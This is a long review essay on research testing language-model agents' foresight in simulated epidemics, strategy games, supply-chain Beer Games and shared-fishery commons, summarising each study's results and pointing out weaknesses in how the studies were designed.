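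The main vaccination results probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers asked for the lowest reasoning setting each model offered. In an earlier run at the default settings, the average error was 0.47 instead of 0.65. Both figures use an older answer key, which pooled runs with similar infection counts on day 20 instead of replaying one saved state, and the two runs may differ in other ways. The main results also come from just four epidemics that differ in a single number. Vaccination is one of the best-known interventions, and epidemiology textbooks explain its effects, so good forecasts here don't show that a model could predict how trawler crews will respond to a new quota. They also don't show that a model could manage an epidemic itself, which other researchers have tested separately.

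### Learning a fact instead of making a change

Lee and colleagues tested correlational reasoning with FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game based on Civilization in which five computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. They stopped eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times from that point to turn 210. The models first gave the probability of an event, such as one civilisation having more territory than another at turn 150. The researchers then revealed something that had happened between turns 61 and 90, most often that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked again. The correct answer to the second question is the event's frequency among the replays in which the revealed fact was true.

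Nobody has intervened here, so the question concerns P(Y | X), not P(Y | do(X)). Losing three cities weakens a civilisation, but it may also be a sign of an aggressive neighbour who will take more, and a forecaster should consider both. If the researchers had instead removed three cities from the saved game, only the weakening would matter.

Of the 400 cases, 185 had a fact that changed the true probability by more than five percentage points. In those cases, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But across all 400 cases, the forecasts moved by about 18 points on average, while the true probability moved by only 7. Moving too far can give a worse score than ignoring the fact. Suppose a model starts with the correct 30%, and the fact raises the true probability to 37%. If the model moves to 47%, its excess score is 0.010. If it had stayed at 30%, the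 score would have been 0.005.

On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the original ones. For 23 of the 24 models, they were worse when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question. For example, a model might learn that a civilisation had lost cities and then have to forecast how many cities it would have. Asking again without giving a new fact moved the forecasts by less than three points, so the models were reacting to the facts and not just to being asked twice.

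No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had an excess score of 0.089, against 0.064 for the baseline. But the baseline had the advantage of using the frequency of similar events in the other seven games, which the models had not seen. A forecaster who knew the true starting probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. Most of the models' error was therefore present before they learned the fact, so losing to this baseline is weak evidence of how well they update.

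The results don't show that models handle interventions better than correlations. Models beat a baseline that ignores the vaccine and lose to one that ignores the revealed fact, but the two tests differ in almost every other way too. The epidemic report gives every important rule and number, whereas the FreeCiv report is a partial summary without a map. Vaccinating 90% of people can prevent 98% of further infections, while the typical revealed fact hardly matters. Models give ranges of numbers in one test and probabilities in the other, and the baselines have different information. For a fair comparison, researchers could ask a model the same question about the same game twice, once after it learns that a civilisation has lost three cities and once after they take three cities away.

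An earlier version of the benchmark, which Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) published in June, did include interventions in FreeCiv. The researchers switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, then continued the altered game. Information about the change made the forecasts of all nine models in the main comparison more accurate, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.062.

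Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, did much worse. Its Brier score rose from 0.169 to 0.360 with the switch to a republic, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. With an empty condition instead, its score was almost unchanged, at 0.165. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the intervention and not to the conditional wording. That seems right, but the response made its forecasts worse. In the June version, the researchers also continued each game only once, so luck affected every result, and they describe the interventions as demonstrations. The November version has enough replays to measure such effects properly but doesn't include these two interventions.

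### Rare disasters and growth that models underestimate

Many of the worst indirect effects are unlikely, so it matters whether a model can distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk. Lee and colleagues tested this in Micropolis, using 15 cities that ran without a mayor and 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, such as a nuclear meltdown. Every model overestimated the risk, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% when the true average was 1.5%. More capable models overestimated it less, and 16 of the 24 models beat a baseline that used the frequency of the same events in other cities.

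The format of the test explains part of the exaggeration. Eight models also answered some of the questions in batches of different sizes, and their error on rare events was more than twice as large with one question per prompt as with 50. A model that is asked only about a meltdown may infer that a meltdown is likely. An agent considering one risk at a time could make the same mistake.

The models had the opposite problem with growth. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but in FreeCiv, 150 turns ahead, they did so 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of real measles outbreaks in the United States between 1928 and 1962, where case counts 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. The measles figure probably exaggerates the problem, because they chose fairly large outbreaks and started the forecasts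 before the peak, which makes upward surprises more likely, but it does suggest that the problem isn't limited to games.

### Whether more capable models forecast better

In the November results, more capable models generally made better forecasts. Lee and colleagues compared the models' forecasting scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings were identical, was 0.86 for all the tests combined, 0.67 for the vaccination forecasts, and only 0.18 for the FreeCiv questions with middling probabilities. In June, when the benchmark consisted of FreeCiv alone, the correlation for yes-or-no questions was 0.48.

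*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion paper to *ForecastBench-Sim*, argues that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. The June version describes one of its results: at the longest horizons, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below the models' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. In the November results, however, more capable models did better on rare events in Micropolis and possibly in FreeCiv. Still, a high capability score does not guarantee a good forecast of every intervention. Claude Fable had the highest score of the 24 models but came third from last at 90% vaccination.

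Models differ widely in accuracy. DeepSeek V3, one of the least capable, had an average error of 1.82 on the vaccination questions, about ten times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If newer models keep improving, questions about epidemics with fully stated rules will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. Lee and colleagues suggest withholding some of a simulator's rules, so that a model has to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves before it can forecast the effects of a change.

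## Steering systems with delays and feedback

A mayor managing a city's epidemic needs more than one good forecast, because they have to make new decisions every week, each decision changes the situation the next one must deal with, and the effects take time to appear. Psychologists and management researchers have studied people in tasks like this since the 1970s, and many tests of AI agents reuse those tasks.

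### Why people steer badly

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people simulated places to run, and described the results in *The Logic of Failure* (1989). In one experiment, twelve people had ten simulated years to improve life in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Typically they improved the food supply and medical care, and all went well until the population outgrew the food supply. In another, 48 people each governed an imaginary small town, Lohhausen, for ten simulated years. The more successful mayors more often asked why things happened and checked what their earlier decisions had done.

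Tanaland is complicated, but people also fail at much simpler systems. Suppose a bathtub holds 50 litres and its drain removes 6 litres a minute. The tap supplies 12 litres in the first minute and 1 litre less each minute after that.

| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Water at the end of the minute (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 56 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 68 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 71 |
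| 10 | 3 | 6 | 65 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 50 |

Although the inflow to the tub falls the whole time, the water rises for six minutes because the inflow still exceeds the outflow. The tub is fullest when the two are equal. The number of fish in a lake changes in the same way, so fishing tasks are another common test.

Many people assume that a stock, such as the water in a tub, has the same pattern as its flows. In a well-known version of the problem, a graph shows how many people enter and leave a shop each minute. When John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, gave it to students there, 94% could say when the most people entered, but only 42% could say when the shop was fullest and 30% when it was emptiest. In "Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?" (2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman ruled out the obvious explanations, such as trouble with graphs, unfamiliar settings and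 lack of motivation. They named the mistake the correlation heuristic. It is similar to the error in the invented fishing records, where someone infers an effect from a correlation.

### A production line with two stocks

The pilot study *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* put ChatGPT agents and people in charge of a simulated production line for 25 days. The line had two stocks in series, with flows into, between and out of them. Each day, the agent or person set the input and tried to make the output match a target. The agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule based on Little's Law.

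The law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, says that in a system that has settled down:

average stock = average flow × average time each item spends inside

If a line finishes 10 items a day and each item spends 8 days in it, the line must hold 80 items. To finish 20 a day with each item still taking 8 days, it must hold 160.

This is useful because the output is a poor guide to whether the input is right. Suppose each of the two stages passes on a quarter of its stock every day, so an item spends an average of four days in each. The line is finishing 10 items a day, and the manager raises the input to 20, which is the correct long-run value. On the sixth day the output is still below 14. If the manager takes this as a sign that 20 was too low and raises the input again, the line will later produce far too much. A manager who knows the law can see on the first day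 that the line holds 80 fewer items than it needs, feed those in over several days, and then hold the input at 20.

The agents probably didn't perform poorly because they had never learned about stocks and flows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, a course instructor graded three language models' answers to real midterm and final exams. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 beat the class average on both. They were good at identifying stocks and flows and writing the equations, but weaker at drawing how a quantity would change over time, which is closer to what a production line manager has to imagine.

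### A mayor in a simulated epidemic

*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) tested whether an agent steers better after reading an explanation of the feedback. The agent plays the mayor of a city of one million people and chooses once a week, for most of a year, how far to restrict business, from 0% to 100%.

The city's residents move through four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. If S people are susceptible, I are infectious and the population is N, the number of new infections per day is:

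β × S × I / N, where β = 0.2 × b × g × ε

Here g is the effect of the mayor's restrictions, b is the effect of people's own caution, and ε is random daily noise averaging 1. A restriction level G, written as a fraction, gives g = 1 − 0.8G, so a full shutdown cuts transmission by 80%. People spend an average of 4 days exposed and 10 days infectious. At the start, each case infects 0.2 × 10 = 2 others, and cases grow by about half every week. Stopping that growth requires halving transmission, which takes a restriction level of 62.5%.

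In the first of two worlds, people take no precautions of their own, so b is always 1. The second world adds a loop in which people grow cautious as cases rise:

b = 1 / (1 + 0.0005 × recent daily cases)

At 2,000 cases a day, people's caution alone halves transmission. When a restriction brings cases down, people relax and transmission rises again, which offsets part of the restriction's effect.

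Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan ran each of four kinds of mayor ten times in each world. The first was a single agent, and the second was a single agent with an extra paragraph in its prompt about the epidemic's feedback loops. The third averaged the decisions of ten agents without the paragraph, and the fourth averaged the decisions of ten agents with it.

| Mayor | Total cases, no public caution | Total cases, with public caution |
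|---|---|---|
| One agent | baseline | baseline |
| One agent with the paragraph | about one-third fewer | about one-third fewer |
| Ten averaged agents | about one-third more | slightly more |
| Ten averaged agents with the paragraph | about half | about one-third fewer |

The paragraph helped because the agents that read it acted earlier. Without it, the mayor mostly waited for cases to rise and then tightened. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that averaging made this worse because one bad decision among ten can distort the result. More likely, it made this worse because averaging doesn't remove errors that most of the agents share. If nine of ten agents want to wait and one wants a full shutdown, the city gets a 10% restriction, which hardly slows the disease.

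The prompt may have caused some of the waiting. It mentions that flu season brings 700 cases a week, then gives the mayor a daily average for the epidemic that looks like a weekly total. A mayor who compared the two would underestimate the epidemic sevenfold. With cases growing by half every week, a mayor who waits for the reported figure to reach 700 instead of 100 acts about a month later. All four kinds of mayor had this problem, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but it does make the plain agent's results weak evidence of how an agent with clear figures would do.

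Unlike most control tasks, this one had the agent record forecasts before acting. Each week it predicted the coming week's cases twice, once assuming no restrictions and once assuming the level it had chosen. The total forecast error was smaller for the agents with the paragraph. This is weak evidence of better forecasting, because Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan added up errors in numbers of cases, which tend to be smaller when the epidemic is smaller. A week is also too short to include much of the indirect effect, so a test of foresight would have the agent predict what happens two months later, once the public has relaxed.

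The mayor's instructions included protecting the economy, but the score counted only cases, so a better score did not necessarily mean a better policy. A mayor who shut the whole city for the rest of the year would probably have scored best. In the first world, the mayors with the fewest cases also restricted the most. The second world gives better evidence, because average restrictions there were similar for all four kinds of mayor and the paragraph still cut cases by a third. Better timing must explain most of that reduction. The agents all ran on GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might not need the paragraph.

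### Trying policies out in a learned epidemic

An agent that cannot work out the consequences itself could use a simulator. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how infections, hospital admissions and deaths in each US state respond to a policy. A language model proposes measures, the network predicts their effects, and the language model can then revise the measures. After a batch of such trials, another component reviews what went wrong, such as a late intervention or a rebound, and stores short lessons for next time. Fixed public-health protocols guide which measures the agent should consider.

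The table shows the change in hospital admissions over eight weeks, compared with a reference policy based on what governments actually did.

| Policy-maker | Real US data (Omicron wave) | Simulated Covid-19 | Simulated influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three conventional optimisers | −37.5% | −13.9% | −20.9% |
| Language model alone | −46.0% | −17.1% | −25.6% |
| With protocols and analytical tools | −48.0% | −17.8% | −26.7% |
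| With stored lessons as well | −59.3% | −22.0% | −33.0% |

All these figures come from the network's own predictions, so an agent could score well by exploiting the network's mistakes. For simulated Covid-19, Memon and colleagues checked for this by running the policies in the simulator that had produced the training data. The full system achieved a 25.5% reduction in the simulator, slightly better than the network had predicted, and the ranking of all six methods stayed the same.

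Nobody can do that for the real data, so the 59.3% remains a prediction about a policy that nobody tried. The network's errors on the real data may be systematic, because governments tend to tighten restrictions when an epidemic is getting worse. The epidemic's severity can then act as a confounder, like the weak stock in the invented fishery, unless the network's inputs include everything governments were reacting to.

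The stored lessons can also mislead the agent when conditions change. Lessons from California and New York cut admissions by a further 9.0% in other states during the same kind of wave. But lessons from the Omicron wave, when extra restrictions achieved little, made results 12.1% worse in a simulated first wave, when nobody was immune and restrictions would have achieved a great deal. The agent had learned how much effect restrictions had in the Omicron wave, but not what that effect depended on.

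This score did not penalize restrictions either, but Memon and colleagues compared the language model with a fixed rule that tightened measures in proportion to the epidemic's severity. At the same overall intensity, the rule achieved 59% of the language model's reduction, so the other 41% came from when and where the model applied measures, not from restricting more. Testing an agent with such a simulator measures whether it queries the simulator well and uses the results, but reveals little about what the agent could have foreseen alone.

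### The Beer Game

Unlike the epidemic, which has one decision-maker, the Beer Game has four players, who each run one firm in a supply chain: the retailer, wholesaler, distributor or factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the firm below and orders more from the firm above. Orders and deliveries each take about two weeks. Each week, a keg in stock costs 50 cents and a keg owed to a customer costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the classic version, customers buy 4 kegs a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then on.

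That single step is enough to make orders swing widely. The retailer runs short and orders extra to catch up. The wholesaler sees orders rise by more than customer demand did, runs short too, and orders even more. By the time the extra beer arrives, nobody needs it, and orders collapse. The growth of these swings from one firm to the next is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers usually measure it as the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

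In "Modeling Managerial Behavior" (1989), Sterman analysed eleven teams. Their average cost was $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule would have achieved. Many players blamed customers, whom they imagined to be buying wildly different amounts from week to week. Sterman found that a formula described most players' orders well. With his average estimates, it is:

order = expected demand + 0.26 × (17 − stock − 0.34 × beer already on order)

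Players ordered 0.26 fewer kegs for each extra keg in stock, but only 0.09 fewer for each extra keg already on its way. In deciding how much to order, they counted only about a third of the beer they had already ordered. A player who is ten kegs short therefore orders ten, sees no delivery the next week, and orders many of them again. This is a clear failure of foresight, because the player has caused the coming surplus and has all the figures needed to predict it.

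### Stronger models, shared data and training

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) had language models play all four roles, 30 times for each model, and compared them with more than 100 students. The choice of model mattered most. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Compared with the students, GPT-5 mini had costs a third lower, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model that reasons before answering, had costs 77% lower.

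| Players | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Spread between games (standard deviation as a share of the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The games differed widely even though customers bought the same amounts in each. A small difference in an early order changes the stocks, which changes later orders, and the gap widens up the chain. Having each agent choose its most common answer from 10 or 100 attempts did not help, which again suggests that the agents' errors were partly shared. A spending limit, which did not require the agents to understand the supply chain, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick by blocking the largest panic orders.

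In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested supply chains of GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 agents in which a stronger reasoning model from the same family, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, replaced one agent. When the stronger agent was anywhere above the retailer and the firms could not see one another's stocks, its own costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to self-interest, but their version of the game instructed each player to minimise its own costs, so the agents were doing what the game rewarded. The result shows how decisions that are good for one firm can harm the others, but not whether the agent foresaw the harm.

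Letting the firms see one another's stocks and backlogs removed the problem and made orders steadier in every group of models. The median variance of orders fell from 18.7 to 11.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.9 to 11.9 for GPT-5, compared with about 6.7 for customer demand. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), by Jiang, Hong and colleagues, reports that sharing this information between two neighbouring firms worked about as well as sharing it along the whole chain.

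More data can also make results worse. Long and colleagues told all four players what customers were buying that week, and costs fell by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the stronger models did worse than with the current figure alone. Stock data often worsened the swings, contrary to what Jiang and colleagues found. The two groups used different models and demand patterns, and only Jiang and colleagues told the players the range of possible demand, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

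Training had the largest effect on Qwen-3 4B. Long and colleagues let it play many games with random demand and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs. They tried four ways of rewarding the model, including by the chain's total cost. The one that worked best, which produced the last row of the table, scored each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. All four firms used the same model, which learned from the experience of all of them. When they instead trained a separate model for each firm, again on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. So although they present the improvement as learning from system-wide rewards, the evidence favours learning every role over being rewarded for the total. One plausible reason is that a shared model becomes steadier in all four roles at once, so each firm learns to deal with neighbours that order sensibly.

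Measuring one agent's skill in a chain of agents is hard because each must deal with the problems the others create. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) avoids this by having one agent play while fixed equations run the other firms. Chance also makes results hard to interpret. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) ran three small recent models through twelve-week games, some with a fire at the supplier. When Amar repeated GPT-6 Luna's games with the same customer demand, one supplier's bullwhip ratio rose from 8 to 134. The fire made almost no difference in the first set of games but appeared to multiply the swings at the factory about sixfold in the second. Three games per condition were far too few to tell whether the fire had an effect.

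### A storm warning that raises costs

Current models can avoid the bullwhip effect. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four models in a daily version of the game with an importer in place of the distributor. The agents knew the delays and the range of customer demand, saw their own stock and outstanding orders, and were told to minimise the whole chain's cost. In normal weather, every firm's orders varied less than customer demand.

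They still incur higher costs than a simple rule that orders enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders, minus backlog, up to 20 units. Customers buy 4 units a day and an order takes 4 days to arrive, so by Little's Law 16 units should be on their way. The other 4 are a safety margin.

Joo and colleagues then added a typhoon that might close the port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, all four firms hear that there is a 50% chance that the port will close on day 17. On day 15, an update changes this to 70% or 30%. A closure stops all shipments through the port for three days. In the best response they found, only the importer stocks up, by half of the expected shortage, which cut costs by about 1%. If all four firms stock up, the retailer and the wholesaler drain the importer's stock just before its supply stops, and the warning does more harm than good.

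| Model | Cost above the simple rule in normal weather | Share of outstanding orders counted | Extra orders after a 70% warning (1 = the expected shortage) | Average rise in cost from having warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 69–90% | 0.9 | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 47–80% | 1.8 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 52–84% | 3.3 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | at most 27% | 2.4 | 169 |

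The cost increases for the two GPT models could be chance, since there were only ten patterns of demand, but the two Claude chains paid more in all ten. Sonnet's loss was mostly an indirect effect. When the storm did arrive as forecast, Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering before and during the closure, and the importer's backlog tripled, even though each firm's precaution looked sensible on its own. Sonnet also counted an even smaller share of its outstanding orders than Sterman's players did.

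The agents' one-sentence reasons show that they understood the direct effect. Every firm in the Claude chains cited the storm or the port in all of its reasons during the warning. But Joo and colleagues did not ask the agents to predict what the other firms would do, so it is unclear whether a retailer failed to foresee that it would drain the importer's stock, or expected the others to stock up and did not want to be last. All four models ran at low reasoning effort and might do better with more reasoning.

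### Missing facts and missing understanding

A player who runs the factory without seeing customer demand cannot work out how much beer people bought, although a thoughtful one might suspect that the orders exaggerate it. The savings from sharing the week's demand roughly measure the cost of not knowing it. Joo and colleagues did, however, show every agent each day how much beer was already on order. An agent that sees this number and orders the same goods twice has failed to work out what its own earlier decisions will do.

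People fail in both ways too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment in which Croson and Donohue found that letting players see stocks along the chain reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it. In the language-model version by Jiang and colleagues, the effect also persisted when the agents knew the range of demand and could see everyone's stock.

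*BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) separates the two abilities more directly, in tests of AI tools that draw diagrams of feedback loops. When a text stated the causal links, seven language models turned them into a correct diagram in 83% to 100% of tests. When the models had to supply the important links themselves, none passed more than one test, though there were only three. The language models did better when they built models with equations, where some passed two of three tests.

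The epidemic study cannot separate them, because its paragraph did several things at once. It explained that infections breed more infections, which any language model has seen many times in its training data. It also gave the mayor facts it could not have learned otherwise, including, in the first world, that people in this town ignore the disease unless the government acts. And it stressed that stronger shutdowns reduce infections, which may have encouraged the mayor to act. An agent that followed this hint without understanding feedback would also have acted earlier and had fewer cases.

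Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan could find out which part mattered by giving some mayors only the facts about the town, others only the general explanation, and others only a sentence urging early action. If the facts were enough, the plain agent already understood epidemics but lacked information about the town. If the general explanation was enough, the agent had the knowledge but did not apply it until reminded. Testing the mayors in a world where early restrictions backfire would show whether they had only learned to act sooner.

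## Simulated ecosystems and shared natural resources

A shared fishery combines the difficulties of the bathtub and the Beer Game. The fish are a stock, so the effects of each catch build up over time, and each fisher's best choice depends on what the others do. Many ecological tests of AI agents use a similar setup. When the fish run out, it is often hard to tell whether the agents failed to foresee it or foresaw it and kept fishing.

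### A lake that doubles every month

Several of these tests build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

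If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), up to the limit. The stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the group can safely catch half of what is there. In a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 tons each. This is what happens if each agent takes 11:

| Month | Fish at the start (tons) | Catch (tons) | Fish left (tons) | Fish next month (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
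| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If each member of the group takes one extra ton every month, the lake is empty after four months, because the missing fish don't breed and the shortfall grows from 10 tons to 30 and then 70. The group catches 195 tons in total instead of the 600 it could have caught over the year. Overfishing for a single month is much easier to repair. If the group catches 60 tons once, the lake holds 80 the next month, and a catch of 30 restores it to 100. The 10 extra tons therefore reduce the next month's catch by 20 tons.

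An agent that catches an extra ton of fish keeps all of it, but if all five agents share the later loss of two tons equally, that agent loses only 0.4 tons. It can therefore predict the loss correctly and still choose to overfish.

### The first results

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two other settings with the same growth rules, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The instructions explained how the resource grows. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the others never did, and four models, including Llama 3 70B, used up the entire resource in the first month of every run.

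Piatti and colleagues suggest that the models could not work out the long-term effects of greedy choices. Part of their evidence comes from a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the resource will shrink next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the simulator calculated that amount from the safe limit, so an agent could do better just by not exceeding it, without thinking about anyone else. Asking the moral question without giving the number would show how much the reasoning itself helped.

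Piatti and colleagues also gave the models written problems about the same worlds. Models that more often chose a sustainable catch when deciding alone also survived longer in the simulation, and this measure accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. Because the models differed widely in general ability, however, many other tests might have predicted survival nearly as well. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount in at most 30% of the problems in which it decided alone, so the successful groups must have relied heavily on their monthly discussions. When the researchers stopped the agents from talking, overuse rose by 22%.

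### Healthy lakes and starving fishers

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight newer models in a version of the fishery where each agent needs 7 tons a round to survive. An agent that falls short draws on its savings and drops out permanently when they run out. Five agents together need 35 tons a round, well below the 50 tons that a full lake can supply. Each reported result comes from five runs of up to 12 rounds.

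| Model | Lake and at least one agent lasted 12 rounds | Lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved | Average number of agents alive at the end | Nobody starved when the lake shrank to 65 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 3.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 4.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 4.6 | 40% |
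| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 3.8 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 1.6 | 0% |

Most of these models sustained the lake more often than the 2024 models did, although none is among the strongest models of 2026. The comparison is rough because Rehm used only the fishery, which was the easiest of the three original settings, and the 7-ton requirement may have given the models a hint about how much to catch.

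Mistral Large 3 fished too little. Its groups never caught more than the lake could sustain, but on average fewer than two of the five agents survived. The rest starved while the lake stayed healthy. The model would have had a perfect score on the original GovSim survival rate, which depends only on the fish.

GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect record in the standard lake, where its groups caught exactly 420 tons in every run, the amount five agents catch if each takes the minimum of 7 tons a round for 12 rounds. In another version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 65 tons, which supports a catch of only 32.5 tons a round. For everyone to survive, the group must catch extra while fish are plentiful and save it. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4 Mini kept catching about 35 tons a round, and the game ended in the eighth round every time. Its success in the standard lake seems to have come from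 a habit that happened to suit that lake. But its results in the shrinking lake may not show a failure of foresight, since Rehm's published description of the game for agents mentions only a 100-ton lake, and the agents may not have known that it would shrink.

Rehm also let agents propose rules, written as short programs, and vote on them. In the standard lake, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks to 56 tons, which can feed only four agents. Agents often proposed removing members, but across all versions, only 1.6% of the proposals that named the members to remove were passed.

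Rehm had agents vote on altered versions of a rule for removing agents. They approved the rule 8% of the time when the preview showed that a named agent would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come in a later round. They approved immediate removal only 15% of the time even when the preview named nobody, so the delay mattered more than the name. Two-thirds of the reasons the agents gave for their votes mentioned the delayed harm, so they had not simply overlooked it.

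### The same fish in a different story

The pasture and the river follow the same equations as the fishery, but models do much worse in them. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents that could not talk to one another, all running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted for an average of 47% of the 12 rounds in the fishery, 21% in the pasture and 12% in the river. Piatti and colleagues had suggested that the pasture and the river are harder because the agent must relate two things, such as sheep and grass. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini could fail the standard fishery but pass another version of the test.

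Yuan and colleagues then instructed each agent to work out whether the group needs to divide something up and, if so, which part is its own. With these instructions, the resource lasted for 99% of the rounds in the fishery, 72% in the pasture and 85% in the river. The instructions contain no information about fish, since the same wording was also used for a cooking game and for picking up coloured balls. The model must therefore already have had enough information about the lake, and much of its earlier failure came from not working out how to share.

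Yuan and colleagues tried three existing methods that make each agent predict its partners' behaviour, with mixed results. Averaged over the three settings, the resource lasted for 16%, 32% and 47% of the rounds with these methods, compared with 27% with the ordinary prompt. The researchers argue that an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. That could explain the 16% result, but the other two methods did better than the ordinary prompt.

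In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents that their relations with one another were good or bad, without changing the lake itself. In 10 of 12 comparisons between groups of three, the groups with good relations managed the lake clearly better. Stronger reasoning does not guarantee restraint. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites public goods experiments in which it did not reliably lead to cooperation.

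A GovSim score therefore measures cooperation at least as much as foresight. To separate the two, researchers could have each agent forecast next month's stock and the other agents' catches before it fishes. Alternatively, they could replace the other four agents with fixed rules, as *EnterpriseBench* does with the other firms in its supply chain.

### A hundred steps alone

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) had a single model manage one or two quantities for 100 steps, with no other agents. The prompt contained the full record of the model's actions and what followed. They tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, running each ten times on every task.

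The first task is a plot that holds up to 20 potatoes. If P potatoes are growing and the model harvests h, the next amount is:

min(20, (P − h + 1)^1.1)

After a harvest of 5 from a full plot, the potatoes grow back to 16^1.1, or about 21, so the plot fills up again. After a harvest of 6, they grow back to only 15^1.1, or about 19.7, and the plot starts to shrink. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini began harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in a repeating cycle, and it was still doing so at the end, when the plot was full and could have supplied 5 at every step. The instructions may have encouraged this caution by warning that nothing would grow back if the model took everything, although in the simulation at least one potato always does.

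In the second task, the models had to keep a bodily quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded. They did much worse with two such quantities, even though neither affected the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly, but from step 42 it kept adding to the second quantity even though it was already above its target. It finished 227 units above the target, when the allowed deviation was 10. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 units at a time, and finished nearly 11,000 units above the target.

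In the last task, the model divided ten units per step between two goals, each of which gave less reward the more the model had already collected for it. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 on, despite a growing penalty for imbalance. A hint that balance increases the reward improved results but did not prevent all such failures.

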